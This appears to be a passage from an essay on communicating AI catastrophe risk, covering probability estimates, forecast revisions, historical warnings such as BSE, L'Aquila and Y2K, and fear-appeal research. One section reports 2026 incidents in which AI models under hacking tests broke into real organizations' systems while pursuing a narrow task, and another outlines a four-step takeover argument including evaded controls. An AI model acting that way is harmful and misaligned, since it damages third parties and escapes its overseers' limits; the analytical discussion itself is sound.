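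When knowledge is incomplete, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend replacing a single figure such as 40 percent with an interval such as 25 to 50 percent, and comparing it with something familiar. A 25 percent chance is that of getting two heads in two coin tosses, and a 50 percent chance is that of getting heads in one toss. They also recommend stating whether the knowledge behind the figure is strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful analyst may have weak knowledge if the available data are poor.

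Reports of present harms also need to state their uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of bias in hiring software, where researchers can count outcomes, and found that three-quarters of the results included no estimate of how much they might vary.

On balance, the case for giving a number is stronger, provided the speaker has one. Someone who resigned from a job or asked for a ban because of a 20 percent estimate should disclose it, because readers will otherwise guess, and the experiments on wording suggest they will guess badly. Budescu and colleagues sensibly advise that a message should be as precise as the evidence behind it. For the risk of extinction, "somewhere between 5 and 40 percent, on weak evidence" fits that rule. A writer who has no number should describe the argument instead.

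### Four steps at 50 percent

Many arguments for catastrophe consist of several steps, and writers often estimate the whole by multiplying the parts. The argument described earlier has four: unsupervised AI systems, unintended aims, evaded controls and a failure to stop the systems in time. Suppose a columnist thinks each step is 50 percent likely. Multiplying gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

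or about 6 percent. That is the right answer if the steps are independent, like four tosses of a coin.

The four steps probably aren't independent. Suppose they all depend on whether companies race so hard that they neglect safety, and that the chance of such a race is 50 percent. All four steps follow if the race happens, and none do otherwise. Each step still has a 50 percent chance, but now so do all four together. The combined chance can't be higher, because a chain of events is never more likely than any single part of it.

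One step can also lower the chance of another. If the first systems with unintended aims frighten governments into strict controls, the second step makes the fourth less likely, and the chance of all four could fall below 6 percent. So a reader who knows only that each step is 50 percent likely can't tell whether the chance of all four is near zero, 6 percent or 50 percent.

The columnist can avoid the problem by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened:

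P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 if 1) × P(3 if 1 and 2) × P(4 if 1, 2 and 3).

Suppose the first step has a 50 percent chance. If companies already let AI systems work unsupervised, the columnist might put the second step at 70 percent. If systems with unintended aims are also already at work, somebody has probably been careless, so the third and fourth steps might each be 80 percent. The chance that all four happen is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 22 percent.

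These figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on how the question is worded. The question of whether AI systems will get around their controls includes the cases in which no system tries, unless it assumes that some have a reason to try.

A writer who estimates the chance of a disaster by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it can lower the estimate by adding steps. If the steps are wrongly treated as independent, four steps at 50 percent each come to about 6 percent, and eight come to 0.4 percent. There may also be other routes to the same disaster, which would raise the total probability. If the writer chose 50 percent for each step out of ignorance, the resulting 6 percent will look like a finding even though no knowledge went into it.

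The same arithmetic applies to assurances. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components were independent, a company would need to be about 99.3 percent sure of each to be 95 percent sure of the conclusion. If it were 95 percent sure of each, it could be only about 70 percent sure of the conclusion.

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to rate causes and effects separately, since an effect may be nearly certain once its cause occurs, even if the cause is doubtful. A writer on AI could say, "I doubt that anyone will build such a system by 2035, but if somebody does, I think we would probably lose control of it." Readers learn more from that sentence than from the product of the two estimates, and they can see which estimate they disagree with.

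### What the 2026 incidents are evidence for

Some steps toward such an event now have precedents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the computer systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. The models got in through common weaknesses such as poor passwords, and two of the organizations learned of it only when Anthropic told them. The company found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data.

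By September, the number of known incidents was four. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

The incidents are good evidence that AI models can break into real systems without a person directing each step, and that the people running a test can fail to notice. They are weaker evidence that models have unintended aims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models went too far to finish an assigned task, which is dangerous but very different from plotting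 against people.

The incidents provide little evidence about whether a model could defeat strong controls, because somebody had left the connection open and Anthropic had deliberately removed the usual safeguards for the tests. They also give no reason to think that people couldn't stop such a system, since Anthropic suspended the tests that could reach the internet.

A writer should also avoid turning the incidents into a rate. Four in 481 million is misleadingly reassuring, because most of those transcripts came from work in which a model had no chance to attack anyone. Three in 141,000 is closer to a meaningful figure, because the company had picked those transcripts as hacking tests that might have had internet access. But even that rate comes from models that lacked safeguards and had been told nothing was real, so it can't be used to predict how models behave in an ordinary office.

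The incidents should raise a reader's estimate of catastrophe only if they are more likely when the argument for catastrophe is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a reader gives that argument a 10 percent chance of being right and thinks such break-ins are twice as likely if it is right. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, so the reader's estimate should rise to about 18 percent. A reader who thinks careless break-ins are equally likely either way should stay at 10 percent. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same news and still disagree about what it means for the risk of extinction, while agreeing that AI companies need better security.

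A fair headline would be "AI models broke into real companies' systems during botched safety tests". Adding that AI has escaped human control would overstate the event, and calling it just a configuration error would leave out what the models did once they were online.

### Reporting a forecast that moves

AI forecasts change so often that a reader may see the same forecasters give two different dates in one year and conclude that the dates are made up. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, is a useful example because it publishes its revisions.

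| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 the most likely single year, with an even chance only somewhat later |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | Daniel Kokotajlo's even-chance date moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gives an even chance before 2029 |
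| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | All the authors think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |

Many readers took the title *AI 2027*, in the first row, as a prediction that the technology would arrive that year, a misunderstanding the group later tried to correct. The group had meant that 2027 was the most likely single year, which someone can believe while thinking the technology will probably arrive later. The second row, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concerns a different milestone from the rows below it, so a journalist who presented all four dates as one series would be comparing different events.

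In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had hardly changed and that better evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the large revision less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The main reason was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI had caused most of the increase. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of so large a speedup from AI by November had been less than 4 percent.

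The forecasters deserve credit for publishing that figure. It also shows that either their stated confidence in August was too high or something quite unlikely had happened, and they had not worked out which. A reader should take the new date seriously and expect it to move again. It has moved both ways before. Kokotajlo's own date for general AI slipped from 2027 to the end of 2029 during 2025.

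The new forecast also depends heavily on one uncertain input. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Its calculations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method, and it warned that it had written quickly and might have made modeling errors.

Other informed people reacted differently to the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as expecting superintelligence by 2030, and notes that there are many skeptics. A news story that quotes only the most dramatic of these views misinforms readers about the state of opinion, even if the quotation is accurate.

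A good report of the revision might read: "On November 10, 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed their minds mainly because of one estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Other experts expect it to take longer." This wording makes no claim about extinction, which would need a separate argument about what such systems would do.

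Forecasters can help by saying in advance how they will interpret a missed prediction. Suppose they say that a certain kind of AI system will probably exist by the end of 2027, and "probably" means 60 percent. If no such system exists by then, that would not prove them wrong, since they gave that outcome a 40 percent chance. But they should say now what they would conclude from it, and which measurements by the middle of 2027 would make them push the date back.

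## Warning too early and reassuring too long: what earlier cases show

A researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent still has to decide whether to tell the public, and how strongly to word the warning. An early warning may frighten people about something that never happens, but if everyone waits for proof, it may come too late to prevent the harm.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote his summary in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, society can still change it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted their behavior to the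 technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct controls. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot from 500 testers in an afternoon, but withdrawing it after hospitals have reorganized their appointments around it would itself do harm.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions they could later correct. On this view, a warning that asks for a reversible step, such as a short delay, needs less evidence than one that asks for a permanent ban.

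### A threshold for warning

A simple rule gives a first answer to the question of when to speak. Warning pays when

p × L × e > C,

where p is the chance of harm, L is the loss if it happens, e is the share of that loss that the warning would avert, and C is the cost of warning. The cost includes needless fear, wasted precautions and lost credibility.

Suppose a warning costs 1 unit to issue, the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the warning would avert a tenth of that loss. The warning is then worth issuing if the probability of disaster is above 1 percent. If past false alarms have made half the audience stop listening, the warning would avert only a twentieth of the loss, and the threshold rises to 2 percent.

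The rule can also help decide how strong a warning to issue. Suppose the warning above is a notice on a government website, and an emergency broadcast would cost 50 instead of 1 and avert half the loss instead of a tenth. The broadcast could avert 400 more in losses than the notice but would cost 49 more, so it is the better choice only if p is above about 12 percent. A danger with a 20 percent chance would therefore justify the broadcast, while one with a 5 percent chance would justify only the notice.

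The same arithmetic applies to Collingridge's dilemma. If p is 5 percent, the website notice has an expected benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, for a net gain of 4. Suppose researchers instead wait until they know whether the harm is coming, and warn only if it is. They avoid a needless warning, but people have less time to act. If the late warning averts only 2 percent of the loss, the expected gain from waiting is 0.05 × (20 − 1), or 0.95. Even with perfect knowledge, waiting beats warning now only if the late warning would still avert more than about 8 percent of the loss, compared with 10 percent for the early notice.

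### What the rule leaves out

People often don't know p. Under the original figures, someone who thinks it is 0.1 percent should stay silent and someone who thinks it is 10 percent should speak, and the rule doesn't help determine who is right.

The rule also adds up harms and benefits regardless of who experiences them. A warning about beef may protect shoppers and ruin farmers. If a warning delays an AI system for diagnosing disease, some patients may die, even if everyone else is safer. Agar and Vilaça argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that a story as gripping as the *Terminator* films may also leave people less worried about climate change than they should be. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi described earlier found no such effect between different AI risks, but they did not test climate change.

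Finally, a very large L outweighs everything else, as it did in the calculation with 10⁵⁴ future people. If L is a billion instead of a thousand, the threshold drops from 1 percent to one in 100 million, and almost any story about the end of the world meets it. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* criticizes this way of thinking, in which people plan for what is possible instead of what is probable.

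One safeguard is to apply the rule only to dangers with a mechanism that experts can examine. Another is to ask whether e might be negative, meaning that the warning would raise the risk. This could happen if a warning convinces a government that advanced AI is a decisive weapon and the government speeds up its own program. The larger L is, the worse that mistake becomes. So a communicator who fears extinction has to think hard about what listeners will do, as well as the size of the danger.

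### British beef

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). It had spread through feed made from the remains of other animals. In 1989 an expert group under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported that the risk to people was remote, partly because people had for centuries eaten sheep with a similar disease without apparent harm. The group added that if its assessment was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

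Ministers and officials repeated the word "remote" and usually left out the sentence that followed. In 1990, after a cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beef burger in front of the cameras. By then the government had already banned brains, spinal cords and other risky parts of cattle from human food. The Independent's *Public misled over BSE* reported that officials kept saying beef was safe without always explaining that its safety depended on removing those parts.

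Stephen Churchill died in May 1995, aged 19, of a new disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. In March 1996 the British government announced that he and others had probably caught it from BSE. By October 2000, when an inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips published its report, the disease had probably killed 80 people, and The Telegraph put the cost to taxpayers at more than £5 billion. The British death toll later reached 178.

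The Phillips Inquiry cleared the government of lying. Ministers believed their own reassurances and feared that the public would overreact. People felt betrayed when the truth came out. The inquiry described the ministers' approach as one "whose object was sedation" and concluded that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

The reassurance also weakened the precautions. According to the inquiry, nobody had explained the possible danger to people, even to those who enforced the rules. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard for years that beef was safe had little reason to take care to remove all of the spinal cord, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of it still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat.

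Officials could have truthfully said, "We think the risk to people is small, but we can't rule it out, so we are removing the parts most likely to carry the disease." This message would have done little harm, so even a 1 or 2 percent chance of danger to people would have justified it.

An AI company makes the same mistake if it announces that its model is safe without saying that this depends on filters and monitoring. Staff and customers who think the model is harmless in itself may switch those protections off. "No evidence of harm" meant little while a disease with a long incubation period was spreading, and it means little about an AI system that nobody has tested for the harm in question. Human extinction differs from BSE in two ways that limit the comparison. Scientists could study BSE by infecting animals, but they can't run experiments on extinction. Worried shoppers could also buy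 chicken instead of beef, whereas individuals can't opt out of an extinction risk.

### L'Aquila

In early 2009, months of small earthquakes frightened people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. A local technician was predicting larger ones from radon gas measurements, a method seismologists considered unreliable. An alarm in nearby Sulmona had just proved false. On March 31, the civil protection department brought a panel of experts to L'Aquila, partly to calm people.

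According to Boing Boing's *Italian scientists acquitted of culpability in L'Aquila quake* (2014), the panel thought a large earthquake unlikely but stressed that no instrument could forecast one. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told the press that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving the pressure underground. That was wrong, because a swarm of small shocks makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, though the chance usually remains low.

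Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong shock. Relatives testified that some of the victims had felt shocks that evening but stayed in bed because of what the officials had said. Eos reports that prosecutors accused six scientists and De Bernardinis of contributing to 29 of the deaths.

A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in October 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, explicitly rejected the common belief abroad that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. ScienceAlert quotes him calling the defendants' risk analysis "superficial, approximate and generic". Physics World reports that he also blamed them for uncritically joining a "media operation" ordered by the department's head, Guido Bertolaso.

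At the appeal, defense lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. In November 2014 the judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016, according to ANSA's *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial* (2016). De Bernardinis, who had told the public there was no danger, was the only defendant whose conviction stood.

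The officials were right not to empty the city. In *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (2010), the seismologists van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi compared the costs and benefits of evacuation and found that it would rarely have been worthwhile at such low probabilities. They recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and the poorest soil. A more limited warning would have caused almost no disruption: "A large earthquake is improbable but possible. If you live in an old stone house and usually sleep outside after a shock, keep doing so." The false reassurance did harm because it led people to give up a precaution they already took.

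In rebutting a fringe forecaster, the officials claimed more than the science supported. Experts who are tired of exaggerated predictions about AI can make the same error by saying that there is nothing to worry about. But seismologists have long records of how often small shocks precede large ones, and AI researchers have no comparable records. A warning about AI can also change what companies build, whereas nothing officials say affects whether an earthquake happens.

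### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, was linked to a doomsday scenario before it had many products. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that tiny machines able to copy themselves might consume the living world, an idea known as "grey goo". British newspapers covered it in 2003, when they reported that Prince Charles was worried about the technology. A year later, Drexler and a co-author wrote that manufacturing at the molecular scale would not need self-copying machines.

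Also in 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a joint report that gave little weight to grey goo but took seriously the possibility that very small particles could be harmful. Such particles can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance, and scientists knew little about their effects. The academies advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and to avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

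Four years later, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused damage like that from asbestos. No public health disaster has followed. The mouse study supported the quiet warning, which had required little. The loud warning, about grey goo, concerned a machine that nobody knew how to make and nobody has since built.

Most of the public noticed none of this. In a 2009 review of 22 surveys on nanotechnology, Terre Satterfield and colleagues found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by about three to one, and that more than 40 percent were unsure. *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications in the United States and United Kingdom* (Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, 2009) describes day-long workshops in the two countries. Participants in both talked more about benefits than risks, and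 were more favorable to uses in energy than in medicine.

When people know little about a technology, balanced information can divide them instead of producing agreement. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues questioned more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Half of them read two short, balanced paragraphs about its possible benefits and risks. Those who read nothing had similar opinions whatever their cultural outlook. Among those who read the paragraphs, people who favored free markets and traditional authority became more confident of the benefits, while people who favored equality and collective action became more worried.

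Balanced information therefore divided people who had not yet taken sides. The experiment measured opinions right after a single reading, so it does not show that the division would have lasted. Nanotechnology never became a major political issue in the United States.

Opinion on AI has moved further toward a political split. The YouGov polls mentioned earlier found a large rise in worry about extinction among American liberals and none among conservatives. People who speak early about a hazard can reduce the risk of such a split by choosing messengers with different politics and by not presenting the hazard as a reason to like or dislike business in general.

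Critics sometimes compare warnings of extinction from AI to earlier warnings about grey goo, or runaway self-copying nanomachines, and both describe something nobody has built. But hardly anyone was trying to make such nanomachines, while several of the world's richest companies are trying to make AI systems that work without supervision. AI models also broke into real computer systems in 2026, which gives the AI warnings some basis in observed behavior that the grey goo warnings never had.

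### The millennium bug

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored the year as two digits to save memory, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts and consultants warned that this "Y2K" error could make many systems fail at once, cutting off power, water and access to bank accounts. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 to $500 billion on repairs. January 1, 2000, passed with little disruption, and many people decided the threat had been a hoax. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* says that opponents of climate policy and vaccination now cite Y2K as proof that experts are unreliable.

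Martyn Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K work for several years, so he had a professional interest in the repairs. His *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists faults that engineers found in time. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to January 1, 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at a car plant, the security system would not let anybody in or out. Britain's Rapier missiles would not have fired at attacking aircraft.

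Some faults got through. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger of Y2K before 2000 and argued afterward that most of the money spent on it had been wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points out that Italy started late and repaired only critical systems, and that many small businesses did almost nothing, yet neither suffered much. He thinks the evidence was already available in 1999. Consultants had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur that year, as many organizations began their 2000 financial year. No critical system was reported to have failed, so there was little reason to expect many to fail in 2000.

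Thomas replies that late starters benefited from other people's work. By then, suppliers had corrected their products, and better tools had cut the price of repairs from a dollar or more per line of code to a few cents. Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. By one estimate, it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, about half as much per telephone line as the United States. Still, these points do not explain why so many unprepared small firms came through unharmed.

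Quiggin would have repaired the most critical systems and fixed the others when they failed, which would probably have saved a lot of money. But this approach works only if somebody notices the failure and can repair it in time, and the hospital program shows that an error can go unnoticed for a long time. The evidence does not support the theory that the problem was a hoax, but it does not justify the full cost of the response either.

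Quiggin also explains why so few people questioned the spending. A manager who argued for doing less would get little credit if nothing went wrong, but would take all the blame, perhaps in court, if something did. A manager who overspent could always say that the repairs had worked. In the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, a skeptic compares this claim to a man selling tiger repellent in north London and citing the absence of tigers as proof that it works.

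Exaggeration may also have helped. Thomas admits that people overstated the threat to some extent, partly to sell things and partly to get attention for necessary repairs. Communications of the ACM's *A Tale of Two Thousands* argues that serious disruption could have occurred without the media hype. If so, the hype raised e, but it also gave the public a reason to distrust later warnings.

A successful warning about AI could look just as foolish, because if companies find and correct dangerous behavior before release, the public will see only that nothing happened. Companies can answer the objection that there was never any danger by publishing the faults they found, how they found them and what the systems did before the repair. Quiggin adds that governments should evaluate such programs afterward and officially assign someone to argue against the consensus.

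In other respects Y2K was a much easier problem. Everybody knew the cause and the date, and engineers could test a repair by moving a clock forward. No equivalent test can show how a future AI system will behave once it has more power than its makers. The incentives also differed. Phillimore and Davison, in *A precautionary tale*, note that the companies and governments that usually oppose precautions against environmental dangers championed precautions against Y2K. Firms were protecting their own operations, whereas an AI company that delays a product may lose sales to a competitor while everybody else shares the benefit.

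### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

After Y2K, the economist Michael Mandel worried that people would dismiss the next big warning as hype, according to American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality*. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz had already tested this idea in laboratory experiments, which he describes in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect a painful shock and then canceled it. They showed less fear when he repeated the threat.

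The effect is less consistent outside the laboratory. In *Crying wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. Officials had ordered evacuations in some areas that the first storm then missed. Dow and Cutter found that these false alarms had little influence on whether people left before the second storm.

Tornado warnings provide more evidence because there are so many of them. About three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. In *False alarms, tornado warnings, and tornado casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people in areas where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Such areas may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that frequent false alarms lead to more deaths.

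Stating the probability may limit the damage from false alarms. In *The cry wolf effect and weather-related decision making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide when to treat roads against ice. Moderate changes in the number of false alarms made little difference to whether the volunteers followed the advice. Adding the chance of freezing to the forecast increased their trust and improved their decisions.

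These studies suggest that one false alarm does limited harm and a long series does more. The earlier example's assumption that false alarms halve e is therefore fairly pessimistic. But people get many weather warnings and soon see how each turns out, so they may respond differently to a few dramatic warnings about AI, especially if they blame every researcher for one group's failed prediction. Their trust in the speaker will also matter.

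A warning is often sound even when no disaster follows. If a forecaster correctly gives a 10 percent chance of disaster, there will be no disaster nine times in ten. Suppose a listener thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 10 percent, as the forecaster says, or only 0.1 percent. The probability of no disaster is 90 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second, so if none occurs, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

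A listener can learn much more from a long record. If the same forecaster gives ten separate 10 percent warnings and nothing happens after any of them, confidence should fall to about 26 percent. After thirty, it should fall to about 4 percent. The warnings have to concern separate events, so repeating the same warning about AI every month for a year doesn't count as twelve tests.

Extinction warnings are even harder to judge afterward. People can look back on such a warning only if they survived, so they can't tell from their survival whether the warning was careless, sound or the reason they survived.

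## What warnings about AI do to the people who read them

A warning that AI could be dangerous may lead one reader to look into the subject or write to a lawmaker. It may frighten another into avoiding the subject, or make present harms seem less important. Psychologists have tested frightening messages, mostly about health, since the 1950s, but researchers have tested warnings about AI only in the past few years.

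### Weighing the threat, then the response

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes how people deal with a frightening message:

1. They judge the threat, asking how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they pay no more attention.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and ask what they can do. They consider whether the recommended action would work, which researchers call response efficacy, and whether they could carry it out, which they call self-efficacy.
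3. If they are satisfied on both points, they try to control the danger by following the recommendation. Otherwise they try to control their fear, by putting the message out of their minds, denying the threat or deciding that the writer is manipulating them.

Suppose a landlord warns tenants that a faulty boiler can fill a bedroom with carbon monoxide and kill them in their sleep. If the landlord adds that a cheap alarm will wake them in time, many will buy one. Without that advice, a tenant who can't afford a new boiler may decide that the landlord is exaggerating.

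An extinction warning combines an extreme threat with very little that one reader can do, so Witte's model predicts that many readers will deny it. But a reader who rejects the warning may have found the argument weak. Experimenters could test for denial by keeping the argument the same and adding a workable response to the threat. If more readers then believed in the threat, some of the earlier disbelief was probably defensive, because the added response is not evidence of danger.

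*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined the experiments available at the time. Strong fear changed behavior most when people also had good reason to think they could deal with the danger, and it provoked the most defensiveness when they had no such reason.

### What 127 papers on fear appeals found

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 127 papers with a total of 27,372 participants. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message and another saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behavior toward its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. This modest effect means that the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

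Frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they included advice on what to do (efficacy information) and 0.21 when they did not. The advice roughly doubled the effect, but messages without it still worked a little. This contradicts the strongest form of Witte's theory, in which fear without a remedy backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

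Results varied a great deal between experiments. Smerecnik and Ruiter gave people a frightening message about HIV with one of two statements about condoms. The message improved readers' intentions by 0.76 standard deviations when paired with the statement that condoms prevent infection, but the effect was −0.19 when it was paired with the statement that people can become infected even while using a condom. Each figure comes from only 30 people, so the negative one could easily be due to chance.

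In the 21 samples that allowed a fair test, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. A campaigner who has already conveyed that AI could kill people probably gains little by describing the deaths in detail.

The meta-analysis gives some support to the argument by Trippenbach and colleagues that people shut out reminders of death. In experiments that measured results on the same day, messages containing the word "death" had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for other messages. However, this compares different experiments on different topics, and the messages that mentioned death still moved people in the intended direction.

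Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons to examine separately the effects of assuring people that a recommended action works and assuring them that they can take it. Messages assuring people that the action works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't say whether it works. Assuring people that they could take the action made no clear difference, but hardly any experiments had varied that assurance by itself.

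Most of this evidence comes from health campaigns, where people can often remove much of the danger themselves, for instance by getting a tetanus vaccination. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 in the 11 comparisons about the environment or society. AI is closer to those topics, since no individual can prevent a catastrophe. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for things people do once (0.43) than for things they must keep doing (0.21), so a frightening message is more likely to produce a signature than years of campaigning.

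### Fear, hope and stories about one victim

For an Oxford master's dissertation, a student who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three other groups. Those three each read a different article about how future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the risks, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

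The frightening article produced the largest increases in readers' estimates of the risk and in their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Nine percent of its readers called the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. The hopeful article's advantage, if real, came partly from convincing readers that regulation would work, which fits Witte's model.

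Johanna advises treating the results with caution, because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone. The hopeful article described real work on reducing the risk, so readers may have responded to that information more than to the tone. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which is a drawback for anyone who expects to issue further warnings.

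*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story was about a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

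Concern rose after both versions, and slightly more (by 0.06 on the researchers' measure) after the one about a single victim. Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, and this accounted for the difference. Since everyone read about an AI risk, the experiment can't show how much of the overall rise came from the stories and how much from answering the same questions twice.

Campaigners who warn of extinction can't easily follow the advice to describe a victim, because there have been no victims yet. The most compelling story in the experiment was about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one not taken from a news report. A campaigner who invents a victim in this way should say so.

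### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated the charge that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, had already tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

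The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Even after reading those headlines, people remained more worried about present harms than about extinction. Gilardi concluded that public debate should not treat present harms and catastrophe as alternatives.

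This is the strongest of the AI studies because it directly tested a specific claim with a large sample. But it measured what people thought shortly after reading a few headlines, and months of news coverage could have a different effect.

### Ranking messages against each other

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Extinction came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

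With three messages per theme, one unpopular message can lower a whole theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message the theme averaged zero, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better. The survey also lacked a comparison group that saw no messages. Respondents judged which messages would make people act, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone did.

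A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI in March 2026. Environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job loss 58 and extinction 14. The index seems to compare the themes with one another, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of the people who read about extinction acted.

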